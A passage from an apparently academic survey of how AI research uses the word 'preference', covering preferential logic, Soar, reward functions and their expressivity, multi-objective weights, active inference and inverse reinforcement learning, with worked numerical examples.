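and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost. With these weights, it would rather violate preference 1 once than preference 2 once, but it would rather violate preference 2 once than preference 1 twice. The weights settle trade-offs that a CP-net might leave open. However, an engineer who types in 5 and 7 has made those trade-offs on the user's behalf, and nothing in the formula shows whether the user would agree.

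### Rankings that are not about what anyone wants

AI researchers have also used the word "preference" for rankings unrelated to what a user wants. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In everyday reasoning, though, people who hear that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, then drop the assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

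Pigozzi and colleagues describe a general treatment of such reasoning that Yoav Shoham proposed in the late 1980s. The *models* of a statement are the possible situations in which it is true. Shoham ranked these by preference, which usually reflects how normal they are. A statement α *preferentially entails* β if β is true in all the most preferred models of α, even if it is false in some of the others. For example, "Tweety is a bird" preferentially entails "Tweety flies", because Tweety flies in the most normal situations where Tweety is a bird. The conclusion changes if Tweety is a penguin, since Tweety does not fly in the most normal situations where that is true.

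Formally, this is very close to choosing a flight, because both involve ranking the possibilities, ruling some out, and taking the best of what is left. Boutilier and colleagues mention that a CP-net could represent an order of likelihood just as well as an order of desirability. Theorems carry over too. Pigozzi and colleagues recount how Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman adapted Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining people's rankings, to argue that no universal logic of this kind can exist.

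However, a preferred model may be one that nobody wants to be true. A doctor who assumes that a patient with a cough and a fever has influenza, because that is the most normal explanation, does not hope that the patient has it. A ranking by plausibility reflects beliefs about what is true and lacks the evaluation that makes something a preference in the ordinary sense.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, ranks situations by how ideal they are. This makes sense of the rule that one should not kill, but that anyone who does kill should do it gently. Situations without a killing rank highest, and gentle killings rank above brutal ones. The ranking comes from a moral or legal code, so it may differ from the killer's own preferences.

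"Preference" has another meaning in Soar. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building agents, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s. A Soar agent acts by selecting one *operator*, or possible step, at a time. If-then rules attach symbols called preferences to the operators, and a fixed procedure uses these symbols to choose one. "Acceptable" makes an operator a candidate and "reject" rules it out. "Better" and "worse" compare two operators, while "indifferent" allows an arbitrary choice between them.

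Suppose a robot's rules propose delivering a parcel, recharging and waiting. One rule rejects waiting while there is a parcel to deliver, and another marks recharging as better than delivering when the battery is low. The battery is low, so the procedure selects recharging. If no rule compared the two remaining operators, Soar would reach an impasse and set up a subproblem to decide between them.

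Soar's preferences resemble a person's preferences more than a plausibility ranking does, because they are internal states that help cause a choice, which is what mentalists say preferences are. But "acceptable" and "reject" each apply to a single operator, so they are not comparative. The comparative symbols can also conflict, since one rule can mark recharging as better than delivering while another marks the reverse. "Better" means only that the procedure should select one operator ahead of another. If a programmer wrote a rule that marked operators as better in alphabetical order, the procedure would apply it just as it applies the rule about the battery. The battery rule reflects the programmer's own judgment that a robot with a low battery ought to recharge first.

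## Preferences and reward in reinforcement learning

A programmer who writes the battery rule for a Soar robot directly decides which operator the robot selects. In reinforcement learning, the programmer instead scores the results of the robot's actions, and the robot learns by trial and error which actions earn high scores. The programmer's preferences reach the robot only through those scores, so the robot cannot learn a preference that the scores cannot represent.

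At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent, or the program choosing what to do, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, researchers call the set-up a Markov decision process. A *Markov reward function* likewise depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

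The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up the rewards and usually gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 6 now or a reward of 10 three steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 now, so the robot should wait. If γ is 0.8, the later reward is worth only 5.12, so the robot should take the 6. The ranking changes even though the rewards stay the same, so the discount factor is also part of the preference.

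Most agents also keep an estimate of each state's *value*, the return they can expect from that state onward. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese worth 1. If the mouse expected nothing, its prediction error is 1, and it raises the value it assigns to the sound. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both drives this update and defines what the agent is supposed to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks the two roles are separate in people and animals, for whom a sweet taste may be evidence that something is valuable without being the thing they value. The mathematics below does not depend on whether a trained program comes to want its reward.

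### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis is hard to test in this form, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make it more precise by treating rewards as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way. Under this interpretation, the hypothesis is that every preference that deserves to be called a goal ranks behaviour in the same way as some reward function.

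In reinforcement learning, the preference usually belongs to a designer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can ever observe.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a preference must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It starts from a designer's ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. One policy ranks above another if, from some time onwards, the designer always prefers the lottery that the first policy produces.

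Their first four conditions are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. These already guarantee a utility u for every history, and a designer could simply reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, the preference must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for a future in which step t happens first and A follows. In terms of utilities, the condition says that every step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any futures A and B,

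u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step itself.

Suppose γ is 1 and a traveller may go to the sea or the mountains, with or without a train journey first. She can toss one of two coins. The first gives the train and then the sea on heads, and the mountains with no train on tails. The second gives the train and then the mountains on heads, and the sea with no train on tails. The condition requires her to be indifferent between the coins, because both offer an even chance of each holiday and of the train journey. If taking the train to the sea would mean carrying a surfboard, she will prefer the second coin and violate the condition.

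Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when rewards and discount factors exist such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the formula for the return, with a discount that can vary from step to step. The rewards are fixed up to a positive multiple. Adding a constant, which is harmless for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, can change the task. If a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it finds the exit, and its designer adds 2 to every reward, the robot now earns 1 per step and does best by never leaving.

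So the hypothesis is true only of preferences that meet the conditions. Later work has largely accepted this answer. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), for example, takes the theorem as given and argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed process outside its scope. It is still an open question how much of what people want fails to meet the conditions.

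Some ordinary objectives violate the independence axiom. Suppose a courier firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. The fast route earns £10 but goes over the budget by one unit, and the slow route earns £4 and uses exactly the budget, so the firm prefers the slow route. A day in the depot earns nothing and saves one unit. If a coin toss decides between the fast route and the depot, the firm averages £5 and meets the budget. A coin toss between the slow route and the depot averages only £2, so the firm now prefers the option that includes the fast route. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example.

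Risk aversion can break the fifth condition. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first payment gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent must remember the first payment to follow it.

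Psychologists have documented many ways in which people violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from how the goal can be expressed. This answers the objection when the violations are mistakes, but it is less convincing for the courier firm, which could fully understand the axioms and still want to keep to its budget.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

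The simplest failure needs two states and two actions. Abel and colleagues present it abstractly, but we can picture a cleaning robot that starts in a kitchen and alternates for ever between the kitchen and a hall. In each room it can use a wet mop or a dry one. Its owner wants it to use the wet mop in one room and the dry mop in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which mop.

Let k_w and k_d be the rewards for using the wet and the dry mop in the kitchen, and h_w and h_d the rewards in the hall. The two rooms repeat, so every policy's return has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ²), which we can leave out.

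| Kitchen | Hall | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Dry | k_w + γh_d | Yes |
| Dry | Wet | k_d + γh_w | Yes |
| Wet | Wet | k_w + γh_w | No |
| Dry | Dry | k_d + γh_d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies sum to k_w + k_d + γ(h_w + h_d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards can achieve what the owner wants. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest return, all four policies tie. Letting the reward also depend on the next room doesn't help, since the next room is the same under every policy.

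The owner's preference violates temporal γ-indifference, the fifth condition. She wants the hall cleaned with whichever mop, wet or dry, was not used in the kitchen, so an earlier step changes how she ranks what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that if γ(t) may exceed 1, all the fifth condition adds to the other four is a ban on such changes.

One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. If the state records which mop the robot used last, the owner can reward every switch with 1 point. This resembles Thoma's more detailed options for the coffee drinker and has a similar drawback. With a detailed enough state, rewards can express almost any preference, but an agent learns by visiting the same state repeatedly, and a state that records the whole past never recurs.

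Abel and colleagues also tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward function. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are probably not much like the tasks people care about, so these shares are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. The paper also gives a reasonably fast linear programming method that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in all of them.

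Other notations can express the mop task. In linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what happens over time, the owner could write "eventually wet and eventually dry". A *reward machine* keeps a small memory and changes its reward function as the memory changes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 notations by which rankings of policies each can express. Temporal logic, reward machines and three others can each express some task that the other four cannot. None of the 17 was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. The choice of notation also matters when a program has to learn the reward, because most methods for learning rewards, including the usual reward models trained on raters' comparisons, assume that a Markov reward is sufficient.

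### States, trajectories and policies

The mop robot's owner cares about a combination of actions, but a Markov reward is assigned one step at a time. More generally, a preference in reinforcement learning can be over states, whole trajectories (the sequences of states and actions the agent goes through) or policies.

A preference over final states cannot distinguish between behaviors that end in the same state, but a preference over trajectories can. For example, a security robot may end every night in its dock, whether it left to check the north and south doors or spent the whole night charging.

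Now suppose the owner thinks north-first and south-first patrols are equally good, but wants the robot to choose between them at random so that burglars cannot predict its movements. This is a preference between policies, and no utility function on single trajectories can represent it. The expected utility of the random policy is the average of the utilities of the two patrols, so it cannot be higher than both.

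Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's choices, which seems to violate the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, so that the agent's own randomising can have value. The entropy bonus can therefore violate the axioms or follow from them, depending on which lotteries they cover.

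Policies can differ even when all their trajectories are the same. For example, two security robots might differ only in that one would unlock the doors if the fire alarm sounded and the other would lock them. If the alarm never sounds, they behave identically. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this case and point out that the two policies must have equal returns, since neither ever reaches the state where they differ. A preference between these robots violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a policy matters only through the histories it produces. An owner who prefers the first robot is surely being reasonable, but she probably isn't certain that the alarm will never sound. If she gives a fire even a small probability, a reward function can separate the two. The problem remains only if she is certain there will be no fire and still cares what the robot would do in one.

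### Action preferences

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning uses "preference" for something much smaller. A *bandit problem* has no changing states. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and receives a reward each time. In the gradient bandit algorithm, which *Beyond Softmax* (2025) restates from the textbook, each action a has a number H(a), its preference, and the agent picks a with probability

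π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions. With two actions this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with H in place of utility. After choosing action A and receiving reward R, the agent compares R with a baseline R̄, usually the average reward so far, and updates

H(A) ← H(A) + α(R − R̄)(1 − π(A)),

H(b) ← H(b) − α(R − R̄)π(b) for every other action b,

where α sets the size of the step.

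Suppose there are two actions, A and B, both preferences start at 0, and α is 0.1. The agent has a 0.5 probability of picking A. It picks A and receives a reward of 6, and the baseline is 4. Its preference for A rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its preference for B falls by the same amount. It will now pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55.

The 0.1 is not an estimate of A's reward, which was 6. If every reward and the baseline went up by 1,000, the update would be the same. With a baseline of 4, a reward of 3 lowers the action's preference even though the reward is positive. Adding 50 to both preferences would not affect the agent's choices, which depend only on the difference between them. B's preference also changed, although the agent learned nothing new about B's reward.

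The two quantities differ even more in the long run. An estimate of A's average reward would settle near the true figure, but a preference has no such figure to settle on, because the algorithm moves towards the policy with the highest expected reward. That policy always picks the best action, and the formula gives that action a probability of 1 only if the gap between the preferences grows without limit. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a version without a baseline converges to the best policy for any constant step size, whereas earlier proofs needed a small step size chosen for the problem.

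These preferences fit the behavioural reading almost perfectly, since they are only tendencies to choose. Two preferences may differ greatly even when the rewards are nearly equal. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* (2025) uses the algorithm as one candidate description of how a learner behaves, and *Beyond Softmax* extends it to other choice models. One of these is nested logit, in which the modeller groups similar actions so that the agent need not treat every pair of actions as equally distinct.

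### Preference weights

In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, the environment returns a separate reward for each objective, such as safety, punctuality and economy for a self-driving taxi. Researchers often use "preference" for the list of weights that combines these rewards into one number. The same trained agent can sometimes use different weights for different users.

Such weights, like the hotel guest's w in the previous section, determine a preference only once the scores are known. If an engineer starts recording delays in seconds instead of minutes, the same weights describe a passenger who cares sixty times as much about being late.

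Weighted sums also leave some reasonable preferences out. Suppose there are three ways of driving, scored for punctuality and safety.

| Driving | Punctuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Middling | 7.5 | 6 |
| Careful | 6 | 9 |

If w is the weight on punctuality and 1 − w the weight on safety, fast driving scores highest when w is above 5/9, and careful driving when it is below. At 5/9 both score about 7.3, while middling driving scores about 6.8. Middling driving is not the best option at any weight, but a passenger who requires at least 7 for punctuality and 5 for safety would choose it.

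Fixed weights also cannot always express a strict priority, such as "safety first, with punctuality only to break ties". If safety can vary by ever smaller amounts, a gain in punctuality will outweigh a small enough loss of safety, whatever the weights. Debreu discussed this kind of ranking, which violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for agents with such priorities and represents the priorities with more than one number.

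Keeping the rewards separate can solve the mop robot problem. The robot gets one score for using the wet mop and another for using the dry mop, and any policy that scores above zero on both is acceptable. Only the two policies the owner wants will pass. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The extra power comes from setting a threshold for each score. A weighted sum of the scores would be a single Markov reward, which the mop example shows is not enough.

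Combining goals also differs from combining the behaviour that each goal produces. Abel and Ho describe a rat that at one time wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and at another wants the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best route for each goal could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three.

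### Prior preferences in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, which some researchers also use to build artificial agents. It tries to do without reward. The agent has a model of its environment and a probability distribution, its *prior preferences*, that gives high probability to the observations or states it is meant to seek. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, explain how this distribution guides behaviour. For each policy π, the agent predicts what will happen, which gives a second distribution Q. The agent then favours policies with a low *expected free energy*, a total that includes some terms for gaining information and one called *risk*. Risk measures how far Q is from the preference distribution P*:

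risk(π) = Σ Q(o) log Q(o) − Σ Q(o) log P*(o).

The second sum is the expected value of log P*(o), so log-probability takes the place of utility. The first sum is the negative of the entropy of Q, so the formula also favours policies with varied results.

Suppose P* assigns probabilities of 0.7 to tea, 0.2 to coffee and 0.1 to no drink. Their natural logarithms are about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, so tea ranks first. A café that always serves tea has a risk of 0.36, and one that always serves coffee has a risk of 1.61. A third café, which serves tea half the time and coffee half the time, has the lowest risk, 0.98 − 0.69 = 0.29. An agent that minimizes only risk therefore picks the third café, where it might get coffee, although it ranks tea higher.

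No expected-utility maximiser could do this, because the gamble is worth the average of tea and coffee. The active inference agent does it because it tries to match a distribution that includes some coffee. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives tea a probability of about 0.91 and doubles every gap between the logarithms. The tea café's risk then falls to 0.10 and the mixed café's rises to 0.66, so the agent chooses certain tea. Doubling von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would not change anyone's choices, but here the scale determines how strongly the agent's wants compete with its taste for variety.

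Designers often convert payoffs into a distribution over preferred observations, P*. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), which simulates agents who invest with partners, sets log P* to log softmax(u/τ), where u lists payoffs from 5 to 12.5 and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, each extra unit of payoff makes an observation e (about 2.7) times as probable under P*. A lower temperature increases this ratio. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies the method to a beam fitted with sensors. Because the goal is for the beam to deform, it assigns higher log-probability to stronger sensor signals. It uses a uniform distribution for another kind of observation to express indifference.

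Writing the distribution is therefore much like designing a reward function, as Torresan and colleagues say. They tested four ways of doing this in a nine-square grid, with ten agents for each. *Hard* goals put almost all the probability on one square, and *soft* goals spread it out. Some agents had a goal for each step of the route, and others had only a final goal. With hard goals at every step, all ten agents reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal did worse but learned more about the grid. At times they rated failing policies above successful ones, because they had seldom tried the failing ones and did not know where those led. This ignorance lowered the risk, because a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

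One objection to calling a preference a prior probability is that this confuses wanting with expecting. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, distinguish beliefs, which concern what is probable, from desires, which concern what is valuable. A family that has planned a picnic may want sunshine and expect rain. If wanting sunshine meant predicting it, a bad forecast should make them want it less. The literature sometimes blurs the two. *Learned uncertainty* describes prior preferences as preferences used as predictions, and *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes goals as the outcomes that "we realistically expect (hope)" to reach.

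The charge of confusion can be answered from the formulas, in which Q and P* are separate distributions. The family's Q can give rain a probability of 0.9 while their P* gives sunshine 0.9, and a new forecast changes only Q. But this separation also makes P* look less like an expectation, because a probability that exists to rank outcomes and that no evidence is allowed to change works as a utility function.

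Some defenders want to keep the stronger claim that desire is a kind of prediction. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, build on the idea that the brain gives priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors" and connect with feeling. On this view, the picnickers' wish could persist despite the forecast because it has priority over the incoming evidence. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, denies that we need a sharp division between belief and desire, and treats desire as an inference that starts from the agent's feelings and ends in confidence about how to act. Both proposals still have to explain why some predictions lead people to change the world while others lead them to change their minds, which is the ordinary difference between wanting and expecting.

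The link with utility is also looser than the logarithm implies. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) derives a preference distribution from an economic agent with a utility function and limited capacity to deliberate, and compares it with the one in active inference. The two distributions can differ when the agent observes only part of its environment. In the case the paper examines, they match only if utility is linear or if active inference allows each agent its own utility function. Allowing individual utility functions would bring back the subjective preferences that, on the paper's reading, the philosophy behind active inference was meant to avoid.

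## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns how to behave. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program observes how a person behaves and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This function is the program's estimate of the person's preferences. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested using the method to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

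A program could copy what a person does instead of inferring their preferences, which works as long as new situations resemble the old ones. But if a driver has always taken the same bridge, a program that copies her has little basis for choosing another route when the bridge closes. A program that has estimated how much she minds traffic, distance and hills can still rank the other routes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this second approach. Researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

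Many methods work by trial and error. The program guesses a reward function, predicts how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the prediction with the person's recorded behaviour and adjusts its guess. To predict behaviour, it needs a model of how people act on what they want, and most of the difficulty comes from that model.

### Noisy rationality

Ng and Russell began by assuming that people always act optimally. But many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, because nothing is worth more than anything else. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible, but offered this only as a heuristic.

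Most later work assumes that people usually choose well and sometimes slip. In the *Boltzmann* or noisily rational model, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = e^βU(a) / Σ e^βU(b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. U(a) is the expected utility of the action, including everything it leads to later, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

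Suppose a woman chooses between a vegetarian café, with utility 5, and a doughnut shop, with utility 3. If β is 0.2, she picks the café 60 per cent of the time. If β is 2, she picks it 98 per cent of the time.

Now suppose we know only that she went to the café on 60 days out of 100. If β is 0.2, the best estimate is that the café is better by about 2. If β is 2, it is better by only about 0.2. Her choices determine only the product of β and the gap in utility, so we need other information to separate the two. Her choices also don't show that β is positive. If β is −0.2, the same record implies that the doughnut shop is better by about 2 and that she tends to pick the worse option.

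The Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward in this case, since someone with no preferences would choose each place about half the time. But it leaves open how to interpret the 40 doughnut days. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula from a model in which people make no mistakes, but the observer can't see part of each option's utility, which can depend on things like the chooser's mood that day. If the woman chose doughnuts by mistake on those 40 days, an assistant that steers her towards the café would be helping her, but if she wanted a doughnut each time, it would be getting in her way.

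One value of β may also be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own parameter for how carefully the person attends to it. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might always keep it upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot should treat these demonstrations as weak evidence of the person's preferences about the laptop. The robot also explains the preferences it has inferred in ordinary language, so the person can correct them.

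### When people are wrong in a consistent way

Random slips tend to average out over a long record of behaviour, but systematic mistakes do not. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. He underestimated the work, as people often do. A model that treats all mistakes as random noise cannot distinguish him from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

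*Human irrationality* (2021) tested the effect of such errors with simulated people. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Some biases made inference easier when the program had a correct model of them. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced the accuracy of inference far more than the biases themselves did.

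Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that methods which assume perfect rationality tolerate no error in that assumption, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, at least in the sense that the inferred reward still leads to the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they find that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This result concerns what can happen, and the Google Maps project suggests that inference often works better in practice. But drivers have a lot of experience choosing routes, and a poor recommendation usually delays them by only a few minutes.

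### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate a person's preferences from her biases using her behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

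Suppose the woman sets out for the café, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. Most people would guess that she preferred the café but gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann's method yields three other explanations, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward for going in | Reward for walking on |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
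| Indifferent: goes in whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for everything else she does. The rational planner is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she would do in each situation, the anti-rational planner with a reward of −1, and the indifferent planner contains a list of her actions. All three fit her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer won't help tell them apart. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

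Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a machine adopts to help a person, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. In any correct pair, applying the planner to the reward reproduces the woman's behaviour, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because each consists of a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code.

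The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, when it operates, and which actions count as mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Observers who agree about all of someone's behaviour can still disagree about which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

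Favouring simple explanations also doesn't rule out the opposite of the truth. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. The woman might therefore want everything she seems to avoid and be extremely bad at getting it.

The theorem covers the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would at best be as simple as its opposite, so it could not be identified by simplicity alone. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

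### Adding assumptions

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result does not rule out inferring preferences once some of these assumptions are made, so the practical question is which ones to build into a system.

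One approach is to model particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the source of the café and doughnut shop example, models temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the utility of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days about 3.4. A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind when the $100 becomes available.

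A person who tends to give in to doughnuts when she is near them may be naive and walk past the shop expecting to resist, or sophisticated and take a longer route to avoid it. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise are most probable given the routes she took.

In one test, the person visited the doughnut chain twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A program that didn't model temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts and treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent said that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is hardly distinguishable from an even split, but it does suggest that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever she chooses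 most often.

Evans and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by leaving anti-rational people out of the combinations that their program considers. This is a normative assumption, but surely a reasonable one. Choosing which biases to include is riskier. Shah and colleagues point out that if a program uses hyperbolic discounting to explain the student's lateness, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night. They imagine an assistant that deletes his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

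Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network, using weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and either that she is close to optimal or that the program knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning. Better networks could change that, though the method would still depend on these assumptions.

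Another approach is to combine several kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off as choices a person makes, often implicitly, based on what she wants. For example, when she pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, she chooses that push over other pushes and over doing nothing. A program can then combine what it learns from all these choices, which should help if she is biased in one setting and sensible in another. Combining evidence doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, since someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would also push the arm the wrong way.

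Some decisions are also more informative than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers. If every traveller has a perfectly accurate test result, all officials will make the same decisions, and we learn nothing about their priorities. If the official has only symptoms to go on and quarantines anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of infection, she must think that releasing an infected traveller is nine times as bad as detaining a healthy one. Laidlaw and Russell show that this method can work even if she ignores some of the relevant information, provided she makes the best use of the rest.

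Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These motives give opposite rewards but lead to the same act. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first need to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim to have solved this for human brains.

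### People who are still finding out what they like

In the cases so far, the person already knows what she wants. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program can infer from watching her.

How well a program can infer a person's preferences from her choices depends on how she learns what she likes. Suppose she is choosing films, and we know only that her average loss from not choosing the best one shrinks towards zero over time. The program can then do well at identifying her favourite by predicting that she will like whatever she chose last. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of *how much* she prefers it, because she may end up watching only thrillers whether she likes them slightly more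 than comedies or far more.

If she instead becomes Boltzmann-rational as she learns, she will keep choosing comedies by mistake now and then, and how often she does so depends on how much less she values them. A program that knows her β can therefore recover her utilities, up to an arbitrary zero point, by counting her choices.

### Preferences that change during measurement

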